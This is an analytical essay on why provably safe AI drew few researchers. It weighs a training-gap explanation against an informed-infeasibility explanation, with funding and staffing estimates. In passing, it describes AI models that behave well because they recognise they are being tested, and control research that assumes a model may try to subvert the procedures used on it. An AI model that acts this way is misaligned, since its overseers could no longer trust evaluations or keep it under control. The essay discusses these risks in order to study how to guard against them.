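# Why provably safe AI drew few researchers: missing training in formal methods, or an informed judgement that it would not work

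## Formal methods, empirical safety research and the two explanations

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe. In the basic version, people write a safety requirement in mathematical language, and an AI system may act only where a proof shows that its behaviour meets the requirement. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with specifying exactly what a system must do and proving that it does it. Since 2023, a number of prominent computer scientists have argued for provably safe AI. But the AI safety field, the loose community of researchers, companies and funders who try to prevent harm from advanced AI, has put far more money and people into experiments on trained models.

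Provably safe AI may have drawn few researchers because the people who award grants and train newcomers were trained in deep learning, the study of large neural networks, and never learned formal methods. Or people who did know formal methods may have examined the proposal closely and concluded that it would not work. The two explanations look much alike from outside, since in both cases the money goes elsewhere. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what proofs and experiments can each show.

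### Proving something about a program

Work in formal methods starts from a specification, which Dougherty (2025), in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, defines as a formula in some logic fixed beforehand. Take a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
s = 0
for i from 1 to n:
    s = s + i
```

A reasonable specification is that for every whole number n from 0 upwards, the program stops with s equal to n(n+1)/2. A tester would run it with n = 10, see 55, and try some more values. A prover looks for a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop, which here is that s equals k(k+1)/2 after k passes. Before the loop starts, k and s are both 0, so the statement holds. Suppose it holds after k passes. The next pass adds k+1, and k(k+1)/2 + (k+1) equals (k+1)(k+2)/2, which is the same formula with k+1 in place of k. The loop makes n passes and stops,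 so s ends at n(n+1)/2. Dougherty explains that this proves all of the infinitely many cases because every natural number can be reached from zero by repeatedly adding one, so it is enough to prove the statement for zero and for the step of adding one.

The proof leaves two ways to go wrong. Suppose the programmer had written a lazier specification, that s must be at least n. The program meets it, but so does the single line "s = n", and nothing in the proof would reveal that the programmer had wanted a sum. The other trouble is the machine. The algebra treats whole numbers as unlimited, while many computers store s in 32 bits, where the largest number is 2,147,483,647. On such a machine the program gives the right answer up to n = 65,535 and a wrong one at 65,536. The theorem is still true, but of a slightly different computer. (A tester who had patiently tried every n up to 60,000 would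 have missed the fault too.)

Dougherty therefore distinguishes the gap between specification and implementation, which a proof closes, from the gap between specification and world, which a proof leaves open. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who spent much of a PhD on related questions, distinguishes four levels, with a substantial difficulty in getting from each to the next: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation, and physical reality.

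Provers also rely on soundness, the property that every conclusion drawn from a model or verifier is true, even if some truths cannot be derived from it. Steve Omohundro, one of the main advocates of provably safe AI, gives an example in the discussion beneath Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI*. If x lies anywhere between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. The simplest form of interval arithmetic, which tracks only ranges, considers the worst case for each x separately and returns the range from −1 to 1. The method is sound because this range contains the true answer, though it is much wider than necessary. Engineers use such looseness deliberately. A sound overapproximation is a model whose range of possible outcomes includes everything that can happen, plus some things that cannot. If none of the outcomes in the model is dangerous, the real system is safe. If some are, the result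 is inconclusive and the prover must find a tighter model.

Nobody does much of this on paper now. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the user writes a script of steps ("apply the associative law"), which the software expands into a long formal proof and checks mechanically. Other tools are more automatic. The user gives a formula to a solver, which approves it, returns a counterexample, or sometimes runs indefinitely. Dougherty complains that the user then gets little hint of what the wait means. A newcomer therefore has to learn logic, the exact meaning of programming languages, how to find statements like the one about k passes, and the quirks of a particular tool. Researchers produce machine-checked theorems, verified software and better provers, and publish mostly at specialist conferences on verification and programming languages. They may be too few and too scattered to count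 as a field. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, calls formal methods "a few tiny bands foraging in the Steppe", who use the same words in different ways.

### Testing a trained model

Researchers in empirical machine learning safety train, test and inspect actual models. Newcomers learn to program in Python, train and adjust neural networks, design evaluations, and measure what goes on inside a model. A result might be a way of getting a chatbot to misbehave, a measured rate of misbehaviour, or a training technique that lowers the rate. Researchers publish this work at the large machine learning conferences, on the websites of AI companies, and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the safety field argues in public.

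The literatures on formal methods and empirical AI safety barely overlap. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document from the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), reports that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at top AI conferences mention keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods, and that benchmarks are by far the most common way of assessing a system. A keyword count is crude, but no plausible correction would make the figure large. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists formal methods researchers among four communities whose ideas AI safety needs, alongside those studying machine learning theory, foundation models, and human-AI interaction. It describes all four as only just starting on the problem, each from its own direction.

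A great advantage of experiments is that they test the system people will use, with its actual weights on its actual hardware. They can show that a chatbot gives bad advice without anyone having to formalise anything. But a clean result supports only limited conclusions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which its developers evaluated over several months and whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. The paper also considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. One might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car that failed at exactly that rate on average would still complete a million miles without failure about 37 per cent of the time. At the customary 95 per cent confidence, one could conclude only that the rate is below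 about three per million miles. Even that estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and it could become invalid if other drivers learn to take advantage of the car's caution.

More driving can reduce the statistical part of the doubt, but it does not help against a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Dalrymple and colleagues take that possibility seriously for advanced systems. Singh and Chawla (2025) claim more generally, in *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, that formal methods can support stronger trust than intuition, bug-finding and benchmarking do.

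### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro make the boldest case for provably safe AI in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Their subtitle calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. They argue from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Finding one is hard because the number of candidate strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length. The checker for MetaMath, a formal system for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI search for proofs and trust only the small checker, since even a very clever AI cannot prove a falsehood.

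This leads to the idea of a gatekeeper, a component between an AI system and the world that lets an output through only if its proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine gatekeepers at many levels. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy some specification. Provably compliant hardware would run only such software. "Provable contracts" would govern physical devices, which would check compliance before acting. In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism example, a group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the processors running it, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot would have to get past all of them.

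Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed code will generally not be a neural network. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy for easy verification, so their scheme does not centre on proving theorems about a giant neural network, as readers often assume. Neural networks would instead help to discover algorithms, write programs and find proofs, and people would then deploy the resulting programs. The work has four parts: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that it does. Humans keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro call the last two parts really hard today. They say that seL4, an operating system kernel with a full correctness proof, took people "gargantuan effort", and they look to AI to make such work fast.

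The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues is broader than the 2023 proposal and makes more modest claims about each part. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Sanjit Seshia, Clark Barrett and Jeannette Wing, who are known for their work in formal methods. They define guaranteed safe AI, a framework with three components, and treat the 2023 proposal as one example of it.

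The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier checks whether a proposed output meets the specification according to the world model. Suppose a language model translates an old C program into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The specification could require that the new program do the same thing as the old one and contain none of a listed set of security flaws. The world model would be a set of assumptions about what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a rulebook of ranked driving rules, and the world model would have to describe the road, the weather and other people. Onboard monitors would watch for cases where the assumptions fail, and hand control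 to a simpler backup system with fewer rules to follow.

Provably safe AI needs a world model because the things people want to rule out are mostly consequences of a system's output. Without a model, one can verify that a program never prints a certain string, but not that its advice never leads to someone getting hurt.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by level. For world models, level 0 is no model, with all assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, level 3 is causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything humans might want in every context, with hand-written rules for a few tractable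 properties in between. Verifiers start with no testing and progress through standard test sets and automated attacks to a testing method with a formula for how much it has yet to cover (level 8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (level 9) and a proof short enough for people to read (level 10). Ordinary evaluations are thus on the same scale as proofs, but at lower levels. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want levels 8 to 10.

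The guarantee can be just a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases. It is always relative to the world model, so it must account for the chance that the model is wrong. In the simplest illustration, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in ten thousand over ten thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. Nobody can model human beings accurately, so the suggested approach for them is a sound overapproximation, which means listing a set of things a person might do and requiring safety for every one of them.

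They acknowledge that guaranteeing even fairly simple properties of software currently requires "highly specialised cognitive labour", and that a specification of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they hope that AI will do most of the work, starting with systems that interact only with a theorem prover and so have little opportunity to do damage.

### The explanations, premise by premise

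The training explanation is the claim that provably safe AI was neglected because those who allocated money and people lacked a formal methods background. It needs four premises:

1. The approach got less money and fewer people than it merited.
2. Those who decided lacked a background in formal methods.
3. Their lack of background caused the low support.
4. Better-informed people in their place would have given more.

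Small budgets alone do not show that the approach got less than it merited, since many ideas merit only small budgets. A survey of CVs could show whether the people making the decisions knew formal methods, but not whether any lack of knowledge affected their decisions. A funder who has never used Lean can consult someone who has, and most funders rely on advisers for most of what they fund.

One of the last two premises can also be true when the other is false. A grant-maker might give provably safe AI nothing because she has barely heard of it. But perhaps a better-informed grant-maker would have read the proposals carefully and turned them down. In that case, ignorance explains the decision, but removing it would not have changed the outcome. Anyone drawing a practical lesson from the training explanation, such as that funders should hire logicians, therefore needs the premise about what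 better-informed people would have done.

The feasibility explanation is the claim that provably safe AI got little support because people who understood it judged that it would not work. It needs three premises:

1. People with the background examined the approach.
2. Most of them judged it infeasible.
3. Their judgement shaped where money and people went.

Whether provably safe AI can work and why it got little support are separate questions, and evidence on one bears only indirectly on the other. If experts rejected the approach because they wrongly judged it unworkable, the feasibility explanation would still be correct, even though the approach deserved more support. Alternatively, the approach might be hopeless, but funders might have ignored it for other reasons.

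Both explanations can also be partly true, with some funders taking expert advice and others never thinking to ask. Both can also be wrong. ARIA notes the relative lack of attention to this area and adds that much of the recent work became feasible only with the latest generation of language models. On that account, there was little to fund until recently, which would explain the lack of attention without either ignorance or rejection. A funder might also think the approach feasible but believe that the next grant would do more good in another part of AI safety.

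### Four meanings of "infeasible"

People who call provably safe AI infeasible can mean different things, so a reply to one of them may not address another's objection.

They may mean that it is impossible in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues argued from computability theory that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will act safely. Arguments of this kind usually imagine an AI that runs some program P and then does something harmful, so that it does harm if and only if P finishes. A method that could determine whether every program does harm could therefore determine whether every program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disputes press summaries that took the result to refute the possibility of designing safe AI at all. It observes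 that if these summaries were right, the long-established field of formal verification would be undermined too.

The theorem applies to a verifier that must decide correctly for every program. A gatekeeper has an easier job because it can reject any program that lacks a proof, though it will then reject some safe programs. Dougherty argues that a program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false would be bad code, and that a reviewer would send it back. So impossibility in principle is the weakest of the four complaints.

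Many sceptics make a milder claim, that the job is beyond present tools. In 2023 the advocates Tegmark and Omohundro agreed that AI did not yet have all the capabilities they required. They argued from the trend, citing a system that proved 56.5 per cent of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and another that proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. People had already proved these theorems, so the figures are better evidence of progress in searching for proofs than in specifying or verifying new software. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) contends that formal methods are within practical reach as they were not five years earlier, and points to Amazon's verification of its Cedar authorisation language in Lean and to AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An expert who judged the job beyond present tools in 2019 could therefore have been right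 at the time and a poor guide by 2026. Even with a better prover, someone must still write the specification and the world model, and some sceptics doubt that anyone can write an adequate one for a biology laboratory, let alone for society.

The third complaint is that the approach might work but arrive too late. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, one commenter was confident that the effort would take at least "a 5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. Goldhaber and Omohundro were taking seriously forecasts of human-level AI by 2027. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted that, but said the delay would come from getting programmers to change their habits and from replacing physical infrastructure.

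Finally, the approach may be too expensive to compete. Another commenter in the same discussion thought that requiring proofs for all potentially dangerous applications was nearly certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even with a massive effort to improve verification. A company that waited for proofs would lose to competitors that skipped them. Dalrymple and colleagues disagree, claiming that guaranteed safe systems could plausibly stay competitive. Much depends on the law. Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to treat AI as they treat new drugs, requiring proof of safety before it can run on powerful hardware anywhere. Competitors could then no longer skip the proofs, and every company would bear the high cost. Someone who thinks such rules are politically unattainable will still consider the approach uncompetitive, however good the provers become.

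The distinction matters because the feasibility explanation relies on the sceptics' expertise. Someone with a doctorate in verification has authority on what proofs can do in principle and what the tools can manage, but much less on when human-level AI will arrive or what regulators will tolerate. If most informed sceptics mean "too slow" or "too costly", their judgement rests partly on forecasts that other people are as well placed to make.

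### Who has said so

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to the training explanation when they remark in passing that some younger researchers seem subconsciously to equate AI with neural networks, or even with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They are in effect claiming that education narrows what people can imagine. They offer no evidence for this and do not connect it with anyone's grant decisions. Their complaint about money is that AI safety as a whole gets too little.

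Goldhaber and Omohundro observe that proving programs correct takes a mathematical sophistication that is rare in software development, but they are describing programmers in general. Elsewhere Omohundro has complained of "formal methods skeptics" who argue for "sloppy engineering", and he blames a 1979 article by three leading computer scientists for setting the subject back by decades. If anything, his example counts against the training explanation, because the three knew about program proofs and wrote a considered attack on them. Whether or not they were right, they look more like the informed sceptics of the feasibility explanation.

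Dougherty has described formal verification and AI as two cultures of computer science separated by a gap, and wants AI security people to learn what to ask formal methods specialists for. This is close to the premise that the people deciding whether to pursue provably safe AI lacked a background in formal methods. But Dougherty considers attempts to prove things about neural networks themselves a nonstarter and prefers narrower uses of proof, so would probably not say that every version of the proposal deserved more attention than it got. Someone who shared Wayne's essay *Why don't people use formal methods?* on LessWrong suggested that the site might benefit from more awareness of formal verification. The poster explained that the title was the essay's own, and that they had not been wondering why people in AI safety don't use formal methods.

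Some writers clearly do think the approach has merit. Dalrymple and colleagues call their strategy "both promising and underexplored". But none of these writers claims that a lack of training caused the low support, or that better-trained funders would have given more.

The feasibility explanation is in a similar state. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism towards claims that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed its practical limits. This directs the charge of ignorance at the advocates instead. Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper but supported the research as part of a diverse portfolio. The explanation needs judgements like these, but neither critic claims that funders acted on them.

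### What each explanation predicts

The natural way to test the two explanations is to look at people who know both formal methods and deep learning. If the training explanation holds, they should think better of provably safe AI than people who know deep learning equally well but lack formal methods. If the feasibility explanation holds, most of them should be doubtful, and learning more should not change their minds. But people choose their own training. Somebody who spends ten years with proof assistants probably liked the idea of proof already, and somebody who left formal methods for deep learning may have left because proofs had disappointed them. A count of opinions therefore can't separate the effect of training from people's reasons for choosing it. It is more informative to examine the reasons they give for their opinions, and whether those reasons depend on technical knowledge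 that an outsider would lack.

The reasons that funders and mentors gave for staying away should also differ. If they stayed away out of ignorance, there would be either no record of their reasons or a record of beginners' mistakes, such as citing Turing's theorem as if it settled the matter or supposing that the plan was to verify a language model's weights. If they made an informed judgement, there would be advisers' reports and public criticism that address the actual proposal, and there should be signs that funders read them.

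Narrow projects allow a sharper test of the two explanations. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that need no theory of human values, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Someone who understood formal methods and thought the ambitious projects infeasible could still see value in these narrow ones. If informed judgement guided funding, some money should have gone to narrow projects while ambitious ones went unfunded. Funders who did not know the field at all would have funded neither.

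Outside AI, many companies that write ordinary software have staff who studied formal methods. If a lack of training were the main obstacle, those companies should be using proofs widely. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro concedes that formal methods are not yet widely used and that this is some evidence of big challenges. He adds that more powerful adversaries and more mathematically capable AI will change the case for using them.

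The timing of any rise in support should also help distinguish the two explanations, but only to a limited extent. If the obstacle was a lack of training, support should rise when people with that training reach positions where they can allocate money, whereas if it was the state of the tools, support should rise when the tools improve. But the recent improvement in the tools came largely from deep learning. AlphaProof, for example, is a deep learning system that writes its proofs in Lean. The same work therefore improved the tools and introduced machine learning researchers to formal methods, so a rise in support in those years would fit either explanation.

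## How much money and how many people provably safe AI attracted

The training explanation assumes that provably safe AI got less money and fewer people than it deserved. People who call the approach neglected may mean that it had little support in absolute terms (perhaps a few dozen researchers worldwide), that it had little compared with other kinds of safety research, or that it had less than it deserved. Counting money and researchers can roughly settle the first two claims. The third also depends on how much good further support would have done, which requires an argument about the approach itself.

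The money and people in provably safe AI are hard to count, because funders don't keep a budget line for it. The totals also change a good deal if they include researchers who do closely related work but may never call it AI safety, such as proving that a small neural network will never steer one aircraft into another.

### Papers

ARIA's 2023 document on mathematics for safe AI, the source of the figure of under 0.4 per cent for papers that mention proof, also graphs the number of papers published each year. The graph shows about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and about 30 in 2023. By then, AI and machine learning as a whole produced over 5,000 papers a year. Research on large language models alone produced over 1,000, up from 10 in 2015.

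Tenfold growth in five years is about 58 per cent a year. That is fast, though papers on language models grew by about 78 per cent a year over eight years. The 58 per cent rate is also sensitive to small counting errors, because the count starts at only three papers: if ARIA missed one paper from 2018, the rate falls to 50 per cent.

The count apparently came from a keyword search, but ARIA names neither the keywords nor the conferences, so nobody else can repeat it exactly. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Thirty papers out of 5,000 is 0.6 per cent, and the share drops below 0.4 per cent only if the total exceeds 7,500. The percentage may be an average over several years, including earlier ones when such papers were rarer.

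A search of top AI conferences misses papers from the specialist meetings on verification. For example, *Safety verification of deep neural networks*, an early paper on the subject listed in ARIA's bibliography, appeared at a conference on computer-aided verification in 2017. But keywords about proof also pick up papers with no safety purpose. A search for "theorem proving" would presumably find several projects in the same bibliography that train language models to prove theorems in mathematics. Even if the count were ten times too low, formal methods would account for 300 papers out of more than 5,000, or at most 6 per cent. The claim that they received relatively little attention would still hold, at least for AI research in general. Most of those 5,000 papers have nothing to do with safety, however, so a comparison with other safety research needs different figures.

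### Staff and funders in the safety field

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and its successor, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), estimate how many people work on each line of safety research. Both use full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. Each has an entry for guaranteed safe AI that is broad enough to include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as Dalrymple and his co-authors.

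The table lists that entry alongside four empirical lines of work. Control researchers design procedures for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert those procedures. Reverse engineering researchers try to work out the algorithm inside a trained network. Sparse coding splits a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model by training on its outputs, which most AI companies do routinely.

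| Line of work | Staff, 2024 review | Staff, 2025 review | Publicly announced funding, 2023–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–50 | 10–100 | over $10 million |
| Control | 9 | 5–50 | $6,398,000 |
| Reverse engineering | 100 or more (all interpretability) | 100–200 | "Millions" |
| Sparse coding | 10–50 | 50–100 | "Millions?" |
| Iterative alignment | 1,000 or more | over 500 | no figure |

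Guaranteed safe AI was a small field of somewhere between a dozen and a hundred people, much smaller than iterative alignment and probably smaller than reverse engineering. But in 2024 it had at least as many people as control, and more announced money. Anyone who claims that the safety field favoured experiments over proof has to explain why control, an empirical agenda, looked no better off. The estimated ranges for the two in 2025 overlap too much to rank them.

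The funding column overstates guaranteed safe AI's share of the money, because companies rarely announce what they spend on their own safety teams. ARIA said in 2023 that the major companies were concentrating on approaches that "do not target any proof-like guarantees". If so, nearly all of the unannounced money went to empirical work, and the funding gap is wider than the table shows.

These are rough estimates. The compilers describe themselves as non-specialists in almost everything they cover. They used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. The staff estimate for iterative alignment falls by up to half between the two editions, more likely because the compilers changed their guess than because of mass redundancies. Some people are also listed under more than one heading. Arb Research names Joar Skalse, a lead author on *Towards Guaranteed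 Safe AI*, under guaranteed safe AI, the safety of reinforcement learning, and assistance games (models of how an AI can learn what people want). Tegmark is also on the guaranteed safe AI list, but he co-wrote several of the interpretability papers in the same review. It is unclear how much of their time such researchers spend on proof.

Guaranteed safe AI looks smaller by published work than by staff numbers. For 2025, Arb Research lists 5 outputs for it, against 22 for control, 33 for reverse engineering and 44 for sparse coding. Only three of the five are new technical work, namely two benchmarks and a set of tools for specifying and verifying code. The other two are Dougherty's essay and the report of the workshop on the science of safe AI. The output may be low because tools and proofs take longer to finish than experiments. The staff estimate may also be too high, or the compilers,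 who worked through alignment papers and Alignment Forum posts, may have missed results in verification journals.

Arb Research names the funders of guaranteed safe AI as ARIA, Coefficient Giving (the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the grant platform Manifund, and the Canadian institutes Mila and CIFAR. Several of these are among the main backers of AI safety generally, so at least some of the field's usual funders supported the approach. The entry does not include the UK's AI Security Institute, which is listed as a funder of work on lie detection, on removing dangerous knowledge from models, and on safeguards for models that anyone can download. Schmidt Sciences appears only under a neighbouring entry, "Scientist AI", which covers Bengio's plan for a system that models the world without pursuing goals of its own. Arb Research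 estimates that between one and ten people work on that plan and names ARIA and Coefficient Giving among its funders too. The lists do not give the size of each funder's grants, which could be $50,000 or $50 million.

### ARIA's £59 million

The largest identifiable sum is the £59 million behind *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by the British government agency ARIA. The programme began under David Dalrymple, one of the approach's chief advocates, who led the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI.

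Comparing this with spending on technical AI safety as a whole is harder, because the available totals are poor. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects some early estimates. The Center for Effective Altruism estimated total AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. These estimates measure slightly different things. For more recent years, the wiki page *Technical AI Safety Research* gives $80 million to $130 million a year and more than 500 dedicated researchers.

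ARIA does not say how many years its £59 million covers. If it spends the money evenly over three to five years, at $1.30 to the pound, it will spend $15 million to $26 million a year, or 12 to 32 per cent of the wiki's total. A single programme for proof-based safety would then account for a substantial share of the field's funding.

The true share is probably lower, since the wiki's total looks too small. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone. At an assumed $300,000 each, which is modest for an AI company once computing is included, they would cost $150 million a year, more than the wiki's total for all technical safety research. It is disputable whether iterative alignment is safety research or product development. If it is left out, ARIA's programme made proof one of the better-funded parts of AI safety, but if it is included, proof got a small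 fraction of the money.

The sum also provides a check on the staff estimates. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £59 million pays for roghly 390 years of work, or about 100 people for four years. That is the top of Arb Research's range, without counting people supported by other funders. However, some of the money goes on administration and computing, and ARIA does not spend all of it on what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. It has since redirected the programme towards verification tools and cybersecurity. One of its earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of medicine supply chains. Under a strict definition, that work might not count as provably safe AI, although a supply chain model is the kind of world model that the 2024 framework requires.

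Before ARIA's £59 million programme, proof-based safety had no funding of comparable size. Estimates for 2017 to 2020 suggest that this sum would have exceeded a year's spending on the entire AI safety field. The claim that the approach had little money is therefore much stronger for the years up to 2023 than for later years, which matters for the training explanation.

### Verification outside the AI safety label

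University researchers had been proving properties of neural networks for years without belonging to the AI safety field. A typical proof shows that no small change to the pixels of a particular picture will make a network classify it differently. The subject has its own competition, VNN-COMP. ARIA reports that by 2023 formal methods could be applied to AI systems with more than 100 million parameters. Ordinary university budgets and doctoral stipends cover much of the cost, so it appears in no list of AI safety grants. In 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched a programme called Assured Autonomy to develop guarantees for vehicles and other machines with learned components.

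The US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for $20 million of research, half in the 2023 financial year and half in 2024, with about nine awards expected each year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Every applicant had to define safety precisely, list the assumptions about the environment under which that definition holds, and give a way to check how far the system met it. These requirements closely resemble the specification, world model and verifier in the guaranteed safe AI framework, which Dalrymple and colleagues published a year later.

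But NSF did not require applicants to produce mathematical proofs. It asked for rigorous evidence "through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof", and warned that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs might be impossible. It also welcomed work on reverse-engineering models, and required the larger projects to include experiments on an actual system.

NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, on 31 October. Only one of the eleven project summaries mentions formal methods by name. It describes a University of Pennsylvania project that brings together experts in reinforcement learning, formal methods, learning theory and robotics. Four other projects could count under a broader definition. Teams from the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois planned to verify and enforce safety constraints on text and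 other generated sequences. Researchers at Nebraska and Augusta were laying foundations for safety verification under uncertainty, and a Harvard group wanted mathematical assurances about generative AI. A second Illinois team, with colleagues in South Carolina, was developing "Data-enabled Simplex", whose name recalls an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one.

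The remaining six have less to do with proof. For example, a Wisconsin group would detect unfamiliar data, and a Virginia group would look for rare traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail. But the division is not sharp. Princeton's project is a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary, much like a gatekeeper without a proof checker.

NSF does not give the size of each award on this list, but the average is about $1 million. The first round therefore put roughly $1 million into formal methods under the strict reading and about $5 million under the generous one. Counting every project that aims at precise safety guarantees raises the total to the full $10.9 million. The $5 million equals most of what control received in publicly announced funding over 2023 and 2024.

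The safety field's own surveyors draw this boundary inconsistently. Arb Research points readers of its guaranteed safe AI entry to the NSF programme and counts the NSF workshop report as one of the entry's five outputs. If it also counted the staff of every university group that verifies learned systems, its upper limit of 100 would look too low. Those staff are relevant to whether provably safe AI had a pool of technical work to draw on, but much less relevant to whether the AI safety field chose to fund it, since a defence agency's grant to an aerospace engineer is not evidence of what AI safety funders chose.

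### What safety funders paid formal methods researchers

Grants from funders who were trying to reduce risks from advanced AI are a cleaner test of the safety field's attitude. These funders began paying formal methods researchers quite early. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, included verification in its first round of AI safety grants in 2015. Recipients included André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on proofs about software-controlled machines, and Alex Aiken of Stanford, for a project on verifying mathematical properties of AI systems.

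The NSF programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which much of Open Philanthropy's recommended money flowed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's best-known philanthropic funder, recommended $5 million of the programme's $20 million total and described the purpose as finding ways "to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems". If that $5 million was spread evenly over the first round, the one project that names formal methods would have received about $250,000 of it, and the five projects on the generous reading little more than $1.2 million between them.

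Open Philanthropy also recommended $153,820 to Stanford for AI alignment research by Clark Barrett and a student, Scott Viteri. The grant shows that the funder had contact with Barrett, a leading formal methods specialist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. But the grant may not have paid for formal methods work, because its stated subject is alignment and specialists sometimes work outside their specialty.

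Open Philanthropy also funded another Stanford professor, the machine learning researcher Percy Liang. According to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, it recommended $1,337,600 in May 2017 for Liang and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment for four years. That is nearly nine times the grant to Barrett and Viteri, although it also paid for more people. Open Philanthropy later ran a round of grants for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. The round's recipients for research on truthful and honest AI included university specialists in machine learning and language, such as David Blei of Columbia and Dan Klein of Berkeley.

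Comparing two Stanford grants gives only weak evidence of a difference in treatment, because Liang may have asked for more money or had more students ready to start. The deep learning round is better evidence, because the funder chose the technical approach before it saw any applications. Someone who wanted to verify a conventional program around an AI system would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

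These grants show that AI safety funders had known since at least 2015 that formal methods existed, which rules out the crudest version of the training explanation. They may still have had a poor grasp of what formal methods could do. The size of the grants doesn't show whether they did, because a funder who was unsure how to judge the work would probably make small grants, and so would one who had judged it and wanted to keep funding a little of it.

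### Little funding and underfunding

Advocates tend to move quickly from the small numbers to the conclusion that the approach deserves more money and researchers. ARIA counts an area as one of its opportunity spaces only if it is "under-explored relative to its potential impact", and its document cites the number of papers as one reason this area qualifies. But the paper counts are evidence only that the area is under-explored. The case for its potential impact rests on beliefs that ARIA states separately, including the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. A reader who thinks such models are impossible could accept every figure in the document and still think 30 papers a year is enough.

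Whether an approach is underfunded depends on what the next grant would achieve. If another $1 million would buy twice as much safety in control as in formal methods, formal methods would be overfunded relative to control, even with a tenth of the money. Total funding matters only indirectly, because the most promising projects tend to get money first, so an area with little money often has better projects left.

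People can also have good reason to fund an approach they expect to fail. If someone gives guaranteed safe AI a 5 per cent chance of working, but thinks it would prevent a catastrophe that other methods could not, a few tens of millions of pounds may be cheap. Hatfield-Dodds, the sceptic who supported the research as part of a portfolio, could have called it both unlikely to succeed and underfunded without contradiction.

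If only a few dozen people could do this research well, a sudden $100 million would mostly raise salaries or attract people who relabel what they already do. A sceptic can conclude that small budgets were about right. An advocate can answer that earlier small budgets caused the shortage, and that funders who wanted more verification researchers should have paid for doctoral students in 2015, as they did for Liang's in 2017. That answer depends on how strong the case was for the research those students would have done.

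## The training of funders, mentors and safety researchers

In 2015, a funder who wanted to pay for doctoral students in verification would have needed someone who could tell good projects from bad ones. The training explanation assumes that AI safety funders had no such person and gave less as a result.

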